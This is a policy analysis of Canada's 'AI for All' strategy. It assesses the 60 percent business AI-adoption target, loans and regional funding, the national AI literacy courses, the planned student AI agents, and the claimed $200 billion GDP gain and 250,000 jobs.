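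The bigger uncertainty is the ceiling, or the largest share of businesses that could adopt AI. In spring 2026, 40.0 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to what they produce or deliver. If none of them changed their minds, Canada could reach its 60 percent target only if every other business adopted AI. But the falling number of sceptics suggests that the ceiling is rising. As AI improves and software companies build it into ordinary products, fewer businesses will consider it irrelevant.

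Reaching 60 percent by 2034 would still be a big change. Even the leading industry is almost 18 points short, and the average business would have to become much more likely to use AI than the average media or software company is today. A recession or trade war could also get in the way. The Business Data Lab notes that the US imposed a 50 percent tariff on a broad range of Canadian exports after its survey for the second quarter of 2026. The tariff is likely to hurt spending on machinery more than spending on cheap AI subscriptions.

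It seems more likely than not that 60 percent of businesses will adopt AI by 2034, and that might have been true without the strategy. Adoption tripled between 2024 and 2026, before most of the new money could have had any effect. If businesses reach the target, the government will find it hard to show how much the strategy contributed.

### What would 60 percent mean?

The survey sets no minimum level of use and counts large language models such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as AI, so a business that occasionally uses one to serve clients can answer yes. In one passage, ISED describes its ambition even more loosely, saying that 60 percent of businesses "will have adopted AI tools" without mentioning producing goods or delivering services. By that standard Canada may already be quite close, since ISED reports that nearly half of SME owners have experimented with generative AI.

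Respondents also seem unsure what kind of AI they are using. In spring 2026, 13.1 percent of AI-using businesses reported deep learning but 2.3 percent reported neural networks, even though deep learning uses neural networks. The share reporting large language models was 24.8 percent, which is suspiciously low given how many chatbots and text tools now run on them. Answers about whether a business uses AI at all are probably more reliable than the breakdown by type.

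Surveys can also undercount AI use. BDO Canada, an accounting and consulting firm, suggests that executives may not notice AI when it is included in ordinary business software. In its survey, reported in The Canadian Press' *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders* (2026), 46 percent of business leaders were experimenting with AI without a meaningful return, and only 18 percent of businesses were actively building it into their operations. BDO sells advice on technology, so it has an interest in finding that companies need help.

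Data on workers also suggest shallow use. *StatCan's first AI workforce survey* (Friesen, 2026) reports that a quarter of workers who used generative AI used it for almost none of their tasks. Among non-users, 56 percent said it did not apply to their jobs, similar to what businesses say about their products.

A better measure might be how much work AI takes over. In spring 2025, Statistics Canada asked businesses that used AI how much it had reduced the tasks their employees performed. 5.3 percent answered "to a large extent" and 32.4 percent "to a moderate extent", while the other 62.3 percent reported a small reduction or none. Given the adoption rate, AI had reduced employees' tasks to a moderate or large extent in 4.6 percent of all Canadian businesses.

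The equivalent figure for 2024 was 2.4 percent, so substantial use is growing roughly in line with adoption. If the share of adopters who use AI substantially stayed the same, 60 percent adoption in 2034 would mean substantial use in about 23 percent of businesses. That share may well rise, because AI agents can now do far more than the tools of 2025. The government could make its adoption target more meaningful by adding a target for substantial use, which TechStat could measure.

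### What is the government doing to raise adoption?

The strategy offers businesses loans, project funding, an online assessment tool and tax breaks. These measures mostly reduce the cost of AI, but relatively few businesses say cost is a barrier.

A smaller firm can use a LIFT loan from the Business Development Bank to buy AI tools. This should suit a manufacturer that has found a useful system but can't pay for it upfront. Cost is a more common problem for businesses with 20 to 99 employees (15.1 percent) than for those with 5 to 19 (9.8 percent), so medium-sized firms may benefit most. A loan does little for an owner who doesn't know what to buy. Demand for loans could also be limited, because about 70 percent of businesses told the Bank of Canada that AI would have no material effect on their capital spending in 2026.

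Under the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a firm applies to its regional development agency for repayable funding for a specific project to adopt AI or to develop AI to sell. ISED doesn't divide the new $500 million between adoption and development.

The initiative can directly reach only a tiny share of businesses. At the minimum award of $125,000, $500 million would pay for 4,000 projects. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so raising adoption from 19.2 to 60 percent would require over 400,000 new adopters. Even if every project turned a non-user into a user, the initiative would account for about 1 percent of those adopters, or somewhat more if the agencies lend out the repayments again.

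That may make the commercialization side more useful for adoption than the adoption side. A grain farm or dental office is unlikely to apply for funding for a six-figure AI project, but it might buy a product that a funded company designed for businesses like it. One such product could have thousands of customers. Products like these would also address ISED's translation problem most directly.

The planned AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment tool is for owners who don't know where to start. It will help them judge their readiness, find practical uses for AI, estimate the effects on their business and connect with government programs. A website can reach hundreds of thousands of firms at low cost, which the funding programs can't. But the strategy gives the tool no budget or launch date, and owners convinced AI is irrelevant have little reason to visit. Accountants, banks and trade associations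 might be better placed to bring it to them. ISED also promises targeted support through its Small Business and Entrepreneurship Development Program, but gives equally little detail. On launch day, Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Carney government announces national AI strategy* called the details of support for smaller businesses thin.

Firms can also use two existing tax measures. The Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) credit returns part of what a company spends on research and development. The Productivity Super-Deduction lets companies write off new equipment and other capital sooner, which lowers their taxes in the early years. Both can help a company that develops its own AI or buys robots. They do little for a shop that pays $40 a month for a chatbot, because a subscription normally isn't research and the shop can already deduct it as an ordinary expense.

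It is uncertain whether such support raises adoption. ISED cites no evaluation of the regional initiative's first $200 million in its plans for the next $500 million. Counting funded projects wouldn't show whether the funding worked, since firms that apply for AI money are the most likely to have bought AI anyway. A fairer test would compare AI adoption among applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it.

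Britain's experience isn't encouraging. Its Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved software, but the government closed it in early 2023, after about a year, because too few firms used it. Canada launched a similar program in 2022, the Canada Digital Adoption Program, which combined grants for technology plans with interest-free loans, and closed it to new applicants in 2024. Discounts don't help much when owners see no use for the product, but AI has the advantage that many owners already use it privately.

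### The government as a user of AI

The government also wants to lead by example as what ISED calls an "anchor adopter" of trusted Canadian AI, a large early customer whose purchases give suppliers revenue and a reference to show other buyers. The Office of Digital Transformation is supposed to speed up buying and delivery across departments. A new Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows Program will recruit technical specialists who can choose, test and deploy AI systems, because officials who don't understand a product tend to buy it slowly or badly. People are still supposed to oversee meaningful decisions.

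In November 2025, the Treasury Board Secretariat released the first public register of federal AI systems, which lists more than 400. Like the business adoption rate, this count doesn't measure how well the systems work or how much time they save. The strategy sets a numerical target for business adoption but none for government use, so it will be difficult to judge whether the government is leading by example.

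Government purchases of AI could help Canadian suppliers more than they help adoption. A roofing company is unlikely to start using AI because a tax office does. The effect on adoption might be stronger in health care and education, where public bodies do much of the buying and can try out each other's tools.

### Does adopting AI make firms more productive?

Higher productivity is the main economic reason to want more AI adoption, but the best Canadian evidence that AI raises productivity is weak. In the study by Li and Liu, firms that used AI produced 16.8 percent more per unit of labour than firms that didn't, after accounting for industry, size, age, capital, ownership and trade.

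Much of that lead existed before the firms adopted AI. When Li and Liu also controlled for earlier productivity, the lead fell to 10.2 percent. When they added controls for research spending, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and technology training, it fell to 5.1 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant relationship between AI adoption and short-term productivity growth.

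AI may still have had an effect. A true gain of 5 percent would be valuable, but the data may be too noisy to detect it. Controlling for data analytics and robotics may also remove part of AI's contribution, because firms often use these technologies together. Still, the result is awkward for a strategy that relies heavily on adoption. ISED could easily have known about it, since Li works in the department's research branch and Statistics Canada published the summary six weeks before the launch.

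*Waiting for Takeoff* (Vu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Dais, a Toronto think tank, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It compared changes in productivity at firms that adopted AI between early 2020 and late 2021 with changes at firms that didn't. This removes any fixed advantage the adopters had, provided that productivity in both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. One to two years after adoption, the study found no significant effect on the level or growth of total factor productivity, which is the output that extra labour or capital can't explain.

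The two studies agree, but both take their data on AI use from the same Statistics Canada survey, so they aren't fully independent. More importantly, that data predates ChatGPT. In 2021 only 3.7 percent of Canadian firms used AI, often in specialised systems for prediction or image recognition. Today's models can write software and carry out long tasks, so a null result from 2021 is poor evidence about what they will do for firms in 2030.

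Experiments with newer tools are more encouraging. Vu and colleagues describe one in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT worked faster and produced better text. In another, software engineers with an AI assistant finished a task about twice as fast, although other studies found more errors in AI-assisted code. Finishing tasks faster doesn't necessarily make a firm more productive, because employees may spend the saved time checking the output, or the next step in the process may be the bottleneck.

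Canadian workers are also less likely than workers elsewhere to say that AI saves them time. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in spring 2026, 46 percent of Canadian workers said it had done so in the past year, compared with 62 percent globally, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor. Canadians are unusually nervous about AI, which may affect their answers, but the result fits the other signs of shallow use.

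Productivity gains may still come. Wyonch points out that general-purpose technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity across an economy, because firms first have to invest in data, skills and new ways of organising work. AI is improving much faster than electric motors or early computers did, so the wait could be shorter. But if Wyonch is right about the cause of the delay, LIFT and the regional initiative will do more good by paying for data systems, training and reorganisation than for AI tools alone.

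## What free AI training does the strategy offer?

The strategy offers free online courses for post-secondary students, schoolteachers and the general public. It also promises every post-secondary student a "trusted AI agent", but gives no supplier, budget or date. ISED calls closing the gap in AI training and literacy "the foundation on which everything else depends".

The courses are cheap and probably worth having. But they last only a few hours, and the study ISED relies on is fairly weak evidence that training will make Canadians trust AI.

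### How little do Canadians know about AI?

At the launch, Carney said Canada ranked "near the bottom of countries in AI training, in literacy and trust", CKOM reported. The ranking comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). University of Melbourne researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with partial funding from the consulting firm KPMG. They matched the samples to each country's adult population by age, gender and region.

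The Canadian results, from 1,025 people, appear in KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025).

| Percent of respondents | Canada | All 47 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have had any AI training | 24 | 39 |
| Report moderate or high knowledge of AI | 38 | 52 |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | 47 | 60 |
| Are willing to trust AI | 34 | 46 |
| Think the risks outweigh the benefits | 46 | 32 |

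These are mostly self-assessments, with respondents rating their own knowledge and skill. Training could be a university course, a session at work or something informal. The only factual check was whether respondents knew that three common technologies, such as social media, use AI. A country where people underrate their skills would rank low even if they were good at using AI.

Canada's ranks of 44th for training and literacy and 42nd for trust also make it look more unusual than it is. On training alone, it ties with Australia, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. Britain is at 27 percent and the United States at 28 percent. With about 1,000 people surveyed per country, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Nigeria and Egypt lead with about 70 percent, but online surveys there probably reach people who are more educated than average.

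The ranking also doesn't track business adoption very well. Germans report less training than Canadians (20 percent) and the French report the same amount, but according to ISED, smaller firms in both countries are far ahead of Canada's in using AI.

KPMG's summary of its Canadian results, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), provides a better argument for training. It reports that 55 percent of respondents admitted to relying on AI output at work without evaluating it. That is a problem wherever Canada ranks, and a short course might help.

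### What do the courses contain?

ISED launched the National AI Literacy Initiative on 9 September 2026 with Amii, the Edmonton institute that writes the courses and leads their delivery. The details below come from the Government of Canada's release (2026) and Amii's announcement (2026). The length of the public course comes from *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month* (Cole, 2026).

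| Course | Content | Opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essentials for Students | Three hours on how AI tools work, ethical use in the student's field and skills for work | September 2026 |
| Essentials for Educators | Six chapters for kindergarten to Grade 12 teachers on AI basics, ethics and safety, with classroom materials | First chapter on 21 September, the rest through the fall |
| Essentials for Canadians | About 90 minutes on everyday uses of AI and risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy | Due on 4 December 2026 |

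Colleges and universities offer the student course by joining a national consortium. Members also get materials for teaching AI within subjects such as nursing, journalism and chemistry. These materials may be more useful than the general course. A nursing student, for example, needs to know when an AI summary of a patient's chart is likely to leave something out, and the three-hour general course won't cover much of that.

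The student and educator courses had launched by mid-November. Solomon told BetaKit that the public course would reach "every single Canadian" in December, but Amii planned to start with community organisations, which would offer the first version and give feedback. Amii would then open a final version to everyone online in English and French. ISED also wants public libraries to help, especially in rural, remote and northern areas, though the strategy includes no separate budget for this.

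Libraries could matter a lot, because voluntary courses tend to attract people who already like the subject. A librarian helping someone with a government form can suggest the course, even if that person would never have searched for it. Across the 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that 92 percent of high earners wanted to learn more about AI, compared with 42 percent of low earners, who were also far less likely to have had any training. Canada was among seven rich countries where interest was notably low, at 59 to 67 percent.

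The strategy provides training in schools through CanCode, an older program, Global News reported. CanCode's $30 million goes to non-profits that teach digital skills to children and their teachers, with an emphasis on underrepresented groups. That is more than twice the literacy initiative's $13 million, but the CanCode money also has to cover coding and other technologies.

### Are the targets meaningful?

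ISED originally aimed to train more than 3,000 teachers with AI learning kits, which was an easy target. By September, Amii had counted more than 2,370 teachers with access to its kits and more than 6,600 trained through professional development.

The new target of 50,000 educators by 2031 is much larger but looser, because it counts teachers the initiative reaches and no longer mentions kits. A teacher who watches one online chapter could count the same as one who uses the materials with a class for a term.

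The target of reaching 1 million students starting college or university has a similar weakness. Amii's existing consortium already included 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students in total. If "reach" means that a student's college offers the course, the government could come close to 1 million before many students have finished it. Completion figures would be more informative, and test results would be more informative than either.

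Cole (2026), in *Q&A*, asked Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, what would make an average Canadian AI-literate. Linke had no specific metric and said the aim was "agency". That is a reasonable aim for a teacher, but it is hard to tell whether the spending achieves it.

If the initiative reaches 1 million students and 50,000 educators, its $13 million comes to about $12 per person, or less if you also count people who take the public course. By comparison, Amii's AI Pathways program has $9 million to train nearly 5,000 energy workers, or about $1,800 each. Online courses cost little to offer to more people, so $12 can pay for an introduction, but it leaves very little for individual help.

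More AI training doesn't always satisfy employees. KPMG (2025) found that 82 percent of business decision-makers said their organisation taught generative AI skills, but only 48 percent of employees thought their employer's training was sufficient for their role.

Even if the strategy trained all the students and teachers it aims to reach, Canada's international rank would barely change. They would make up about 3 percent of Canada's roughly 33 million adults, so the share of adults with any AI training would rise from 24 percent to at most 27 percent. Reaching the 47-country average of 39 percent would require training about 5 million more adults, most of them through the public course or their employers.

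### Why can't Ottawa just put AI in the curriculum?

Canada's constitution makes education a provincial responsibility, so the federal government can't add AI to the Grade 9 curriculum, make a teacher take a course or tell a university what to teach. This explains much of the initiative's design. Colleges choose whether to join the consortium, school boards choose whether to use the teacher training, and CanCode pays non-profits instead of schools.

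Results therefore depend on institutions that differ widely. For a May report, Amii (2026) interviewed post-secondary leaders, most of whom considered AI literacy essential for today's labour market. But they said teaching was often concentrated in science and technology programs or at well-resourced urban institutions. One AI strategy lead at an Ontario university doubted that institutions could yet prepare students for AI. Free materials should help a small rural college more than the University of Toronto, if the college has someone with time to use them.

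Rules on AI vary too. An article in Policy Options (2026) described a "patchwork of confusion, symbolic bans and widening inequality", with instructors left to improvise. It recommended that Ottawa bring the provinces together on a common approach, provide funding and treat AI as national infrastructure. The literacy initiative provides some funding but can't set the rules, so a student could finish the federal course on responsible AI use and then take a class that bans AI.

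### What is a "trusted AI agent" for every student?

ISED describes the agents as "capable, personal AI tools", and the Prime Minister's launch release promises them to students in all fields, from arts to medicine. A student's agent might search a library, analyse a dataset and draft a lab report with little supervision.

The promise of student access to trustworthy AI tools could mean that the government buys licences from a large American company, pays universities to extend the tools they have, or commissions a Canadian product. The cheapest option would be to certify existing free tools as trustworthy, which would technically give students access but change little.

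Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, is an obvious candidate if the government wants a Canadian supplier. The University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI* describes the university's multi-year partnership with the company. The partnership could be a model for other campuses.

Canada could afford a national deal, but it would be a significant expense. In 2025 the California State University system paid about US$17 million for 18 months of a version of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students. At the same price per student, covering Canada's roughly 2.2 million post-secondary students would cost about $75 million a year, almost six times the literacy initiative's entire budget. Agents that work on long tasks use more computing power than chatbots, so the price could be higher.

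Most students already have some access to AI. A late-2024 survey by the learning platform Studiosity found that 78 percent used it, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Canadian universities are adopting AI tools, but concerns about the technology remain* (2025). McGill, Toronto and York were already adopting selected tools by then. A federal AI agent would therefore matter mainly for privacy and fairness. It could keep students' work out of a company's training data and give poorer students a tool as good as those their classmates pay for.

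Universities Canada and Colleges and Institutes Canada applauded the strategy, according to Academica Group's *Canada launches national AI strategy*. BetaKit's *Ontario universities' report says schools must help students use AI properly* reports that a task force of university leaders warned that institutions need more money and expertise to deal with AI.

In BNN Bloomberg's *‘It changes everything’* (2026), Carleton University professor Adegboyega Ojo welcomed students' access to tools that support learning. *Beyond literacy, students need to be fluent with AI* (2026), a commentary in Education News Canada, argued that students need to learn more than the basics of AI.

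Students are more guarded. In *Post-Secondary Students respond to the Federal Government’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy*, the Canadian Alliance of Student Associations offers cooperation but asks for an "ethical and responsible" approach. Potts (2026), in *Canada’s Strategy for AI Adoption Should Start by Taking Students Seriously*, objects more bluntly that the strategy treats students as "a means to an end". The criticism seems fair for the agents at least, since ISED presents them as preparation for the workforce and says much less about whether they help anyone learn.

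### Do AI tools help students learn?

The effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how the tool works. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested AI for mathematics practice with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm.

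*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time. The study covered two short lessons with strong students, so the gain may not carry over to a whole degree.

Surveys suggest that many students use AI more like the ordinary chatbot. Over three-quarters of the 2,499 students in the study by Gillespie and colleagues had felt unable to complete their work without AI, and four in five said they put in less effort because they could rely on it. A quarter to a third reported less critical thinking. Agents make relying on AI more tempting because they can finish the whole assignment. If the government wants the agents to help students learn, it should probably require a tutoring mode and test it before buying 2 million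 licences.

### Does training make people trust and use AI?

People with AI training are almost twice as likely to trust AI, according to a survey by Gillespie and colleagues. KPMG's Canadian chief executive, Benjie Thomas, goes further and says that higher literacy "leads to" higher adoption. The survey can't show that, as Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge, because people who already like AI are more likely to sign up for training.

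They also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. AI literacy had a weight of 0.11, expected benefits 0.23, and institutions 0.62. The institutional measure combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in the governments, companies and universities that develop and use it. The 0.62 is probably inflated, since trusting the companies that make AI is close to trusting AI itself. Still, the large gap suggests that privacy and safety laws will do more for trust than a 90-minute course. In the Canadian sample, 92 percent knew of no law or policy that applies to AI.

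People also probably don't need to trust AI before they use it, since they evidently adopt tools they find useful even while they worry about them. In 17 countries the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while the share of people who considered AI trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent. Canada had one of the largest increases in use at work.

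Training might even make some people less keen to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. This finding conflicts with the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, perhaps because feeling knowledgeable about AI is different from understanding it.

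A course that teaches people to spot false or biased output should lower their trust in some uses of AI and raise it in others. That would be a good result, but ISED's targets wouldn't measure it. Amii could assess the training's effects fairly cheaply by testing students before and after the course and comparing them with students at colleges that join the consortium a year later.

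## Will the strategy add $200 billion and 250,000 jobs?

ISED expects AI for All to support "a 3 percent increase in GDP, representing nearly $200 billion", and to help create up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. Both forecasts assume that many more businesses adopt AI.

A gain of $200 billion spread over several years is plausible, though a little optimistic for 2031. The jobs figure is less useful, because it appears to leave out the jobs that AI will eliminate.

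### Where do the figures come from?

ISED published no model for either figure, and the strategy cites no study. At the launch briefing, an official said the government had run a "high adoption scenario" to estimate job creation by sector, according to CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). Eleven days later, Solomon cited a different source, telling MPs that "OECD data" showed investing in smaller firms would create 250,000 jobs, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). He didn't specify which data. Both explanations could be true if officials used OECD estimates in their scenario, but nobody outside government can check without the assumptions.

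ISED's wording also varies, promising "up to" 250,000 jobs in one place and "over" 250,000 in another. Carney said only that the extra growth "could lead to" 250,000 "AI-related jobs", according to his office's transcript of the speech. ISED also calls the jobs "AI-relevant", which could include an accountant who uses a chatbot but would have had the job anyway.

### Is $200 billion really 3 percent of GDP?

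For $200 billion to be 3 percent of Canada's annual GDP, GDP would have to be about $6.7 trillion. It is only about $3.2 trillion, and 3 percent of that is $96 billion. Even if GDP grew by 4 percent a year including inflation, it wouldn't reach $6.7 trillion until the mid-2040s.

The $200 billion is almost certainly a total over several years. Hemmadi and Osman reported it as cumulative to 2031, although the strategy document doesn't say so. A cumulative $200 billion is roughly consistent with a 3 percent boost to GDP. If AI's boost rose in equal steps to 3 percent in the fifth year, the gains over the five years would total about $290 billion, and a slower start would bring that down to $200 billion. Anyone who takes the $200 billion as an annual gain will think the government is promising about twice as much as it is.

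It is less clear how much of the gain would come from the strategy. ISED reports forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". That compounds to 1.5 to 5.6 percent over five years. The promised 3 percent is within this range, so by ISED's own figures Canada might get it without the strategy. If ISED means 3 percent on top of that, the total would be 4.6 to 8.8 percent, a large gain for a country with weak productivity growth.

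### What do other estimates suggest?

Other forecasters have produced very different numbers, partly because they cover different technologies and periods. The consulting firm Deloitte prepared one estimate for the Vector Institute's *The Economic Impact of Public Investment and Growing Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. Research Money's *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly boost Canada’s GDP and productivity* reports another Deloitte estimate, which was prepared for Scale AI and covers three industries. *Going All In on Automation* (2026), by Signal49 Research (formerly the Conference Board of Canada), models the full adoption of AI, robots, driverless vehicles and other automation.

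| Estimate | Gain in GDP or productivity | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strategy | Nearly $200 billion | Total, apparently to 2031 |
| Generative AI alone, cited by ISED without a source | $187 billion a year | By 2030 |
| Deloitte for the Vector Institute | $298 billion | Total, 2025 to 2035 |
| Deloitte for Scale AI (finance, manufacturing and retail) | $18 billion to $33 billion | Total over five years |
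| Signal49 Research, full automation | $417 billion a year | By 2045 |

The Vector estimate is the closest comparison. It averages about $30 billion a year in 2017 prices, or nearly $40 billion in today's, close to the strategy's $40 billion. But it covers a period twice as long, and gains from a new technology tend to arrive late, so its total by 2031 would probably be well under $200 billion. Deloitte also expects AI to raise labour productivity by only 1.5 percent by 2035, half of what ISED hopes for.

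Signal49's scenario is meant to be the fastest plausible path. It assumes no financing problems, regulatory delays or resistance from workers, and it leaves out the cost of the investment. Even so, it adds an average of only 0.5 percentage points a year to GDP growth, or about 2.5 percent over five years.

These comparisons make 3 percent by 2031 look ambitious. But the estimates could be too low, because Deloitte finished its analysis in October 2025 and AI agents have become much more capable since then. The bigger doubt is how quickly firms can turn better AI into more output. Canadian studies have not yet detected an increase in output from AI.

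### Are the 250,000 jobs a net gain?

The GDP forecast suggests that the 250,000 jobs aren't a net gain. GDP is the number of hours worked multiplied by output per hour. If the 3 percent increase comes from labour productivity, as ISED writes, total hours don't have to rise, and the new jobs could replace old ones. A net gain of 250,000 jobs would increase employment by about 1.2 percent and should add to GDP on top of the 3 percent.

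Reporters repeatedly asked officials how many jobs AI adoption would eliminate, but the officials didn't answer, according to Global News. In January, Signal49 Research's *Understanding the Influence of AI on Employment* (2026) had forecast that employment would drop by 2.6 percent, or 555,000 jobs, by 2030 and then recover, according to HRD's *AI to cost Canada 555,000 jobs by 2030 before rebounding*. The widely reported forecast drew on estimates of which tasks technology could perform (53 percent of them), how much productivity would rise and how likely employers were to replace the work. Officials told reporters they neither contested nor agreed with the forecast but would monitor displacement, CP24 reported.

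Signal49's figure appears to describe the change in total employment, which already includes some new jobs, so it would probably be a mistake to subtract one number from the other and predict a net loss of about 300,000 jobs.

Signal49's full-automation scenario, published after the strategy, is a better test of what very high adoption might do. Under that scenario, Canada has 142,000 fewer jobs in 2032 than in 2025, and 1.2 million fewer than in Signal49's ordinary forecast. Unemployment peaks at 10.3 percent in 2033, compared with 5.8 percent in the ordinary forecast. By 2045 employment has almost caught up, but only after governments spend heavily on health care, education, defence and infrastructure.

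Signal49's scenario is a stress test, not a prediction. The model can't include occupations that don't exist yet, and unemployment rises so far partly because the model keeps immigration the same when jobs are scarce. But ISED's scenario also assumes high adoption, and it results in a gain of 250,000 jobs by 2031, while Signal49's results in a loss by 2032. The difference may be partly because ISED counted only the jobs gained.

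A gross gain of 250,000 jobs isn't outlandish. ISED counts 150,000 jobs directly associated with AI today, so reaching 400,000 by 2031 would take growth of about 22 percent a year. The Vector Institute's *New study reveals AI’s $100B economic impact across Canada* (2025) reports that Ontario alone added more than 17,000 AI-related jobs in a year, about a third of the 50,000 a year the whole country would need. A loose definition of "AI-relevant" would make the target even easier to reach.

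### What has AI done to Canadian jobs so far?

AI has so far had little visible effect on employment in the national data. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, groups occupations by their exposure to AI and by whether AI is likely to complement the worker. Employment generally grew in all these groups from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025.

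About 60 percent of Canadian workers are in jobs exposed to AI, which might compete with roughly half of them and help the other half, according to HRD's *Ottawa won't say how many jobs AI will destroy*. Exposure is a poor guide to job losses, however, because actual losses have rarely followed such estimates closely. Wyonch (2026), in a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, recalls that researchers a decade ago considered 35 to 42 percent of the labour force at high risk of automation.

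Employers mostly report no effect on jobs either. According to Wyonch, 89.4 percent of the businesses that brought in AI in 2025 said it hadn't changed how many people they employed, and about 70 percent of firms planning to adopt it expected the same. Only 12.2 percent of businesses used AI that year, so the remaining 10.6 percent of adopters amount to about 1.3 percent of all businesses, and some of those may have hired more people.

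Younger workers are the main worry. Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew more slowly for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and more slowly for people without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. In February 2026, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem warned that AI may already be reducing the number of entry-level jobs, Global News reported.

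The evidence that AI has reduced hiring is still fairly weak. According to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*, businesses have been hiring less since chatbots became widely available, regardless of how exposed the jobs are to AI. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen most in the exposed jobs. Signal49 also points to trade disputes and low consumer sentiment, and it describes layoffs from AI as "largely non-existent".

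Job advertisements support the same conclusion. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divided Canadian occupations into four groups by AI exposure and counted online postings. Between 2024 and 2025, postings rose only in the most exposed group, by about 85,000 to around 1.4 million. Over the longer term, though, postings have grown faster in less exposed occupations. The counts can also hide a shift from junior to senior roles, which would matter to new graduates.

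All of this evidence concerns AI from 2025 or earlier. Employers needed staff to supervise those tools closely, while newer agents can finish a day's work in some jobs. The data are good evidence that mass layoffs hadn't begun, but much weaker evidence that they won't happen by 2031.

### What are the 90,000 opportunities for young people?

The strategy promises up to 90,000 "AI-related jobs and work placement opportunities" for young Canadians by 2031. ISED divides them among existing programs.

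| Program | Number | Usual form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs | 45,000 | Subsidised student placements and summer jobs |
| Skills for Success and other initiatives | 35,000 | Skills training; ISED doesn't specify the rest |
| Mitacs ADOPT and AI+X | 10,000 | Projects through Mitacs, a non-profit that links students and researchers with employers |

At least half of these are short. A summer job ends in August or September, and a student placement usually lasts about one academic term. Some of the other 45,000 may not be jobs, because Skills for Success mainly pays for training.

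Politicians on both sides have blurred the difference between placements and jobs. At the committee, Solomon referred to "job placements" but later to "90,000 jobs for kids". Conservative deputy leader Melissa Lantsman said her party didn't believe the government would create 90,000 jobs when Canada had lost more than 112,000 since January. Those losses are a fair reason to worry about the economy, but they are a poor way to judge a promise of short placements spread over five years.

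The placements may not all be new. The target works out to 18,000 a year, and the federal government already subsidises tens of thousands of summer jobs annually. It could meet much of the target by labelling some of those jobs AI-related. The strategy doesn't define that label or attach new money to it.

Even so, the placements could be valuable if they are real. If employers are cutting junior roles, a subsidised first job is a sensible response, because it gives students experience that a course can't. The government could measure the placements' value by reporting how many participants have a permanent job a year later.

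### What does the strategy offer workers in mid-career?

The strategy offers less to workers than to students. Apart from the free courses, ISED says it will "assess" training for mid-career workers, including those in skilled trades, and expand employer-led training with a priority on AI skills. Colleges and polytechnics are supposed to help. The strategy sets no budget and no target for the number of workers trained, and Benefits and Pensions Monitor noted that it was unclear whether employers would get funding, tax incentives or new obligations.

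Before the strategy, Budget 2024 set aside $50 million over four years for workers affected by AI, according to the Government of Canada. If 555,000 people lost their jobs, that would be about $90 each. Amii's course for energy workers costs $1,800 per person, and at that rate the $50 million would train about 28,000 people.

The strategy also promises Workforce Alliances in six sectors. Each would bring together governments, employers, unions, colleges and Indigenous partners to identify missing skills and coordinate training. This could prevent a college from training people for jobs that local employers are about to automate. But ISED doesn't name the six sectors, and its list of priority sectors has only five. ISED also plans to use the existing Women's Program to speed up AI adoption and ease the transition in female-dominated sectors that face early disruption.

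ISED will rely on Statistics Canada's AI measurement program to track the effects on jobs. The program costs $4.5 million a year and uses the agency's existing resources. HRD objected that collecting data isn't the same as planning for a transition, which is true, but the government would struggle to plan well without the data.

### How "pro-worker" is it?

ISED defines pro-worker AI as technology designed to augment people's expertise instead of displacing them. Its main evidence is an OECD survey of workers in manufacturing and finance, in which 80 percent of those who used AI said it had improved their performance. But a survey of current workers leaves out people who have lost their jobs to AI. ISED's other example is Maya HTT, a Québec company whose industrial AI systems raised production-line output by 17 percent on average and, according to ISED, created or maintained over 1,000 jobs.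 A factory whose lines produce 17 percent more will keep all its workers only if it can sell the extra output.

The government could make the idea more concrete by attaching conditions to its funding, such as requiring firms to retrain staff before replacing them. The strategy's adoption measures include no such condition. A strict condition might discourage firms from applying, but requiring them to consult workers would add little burden.

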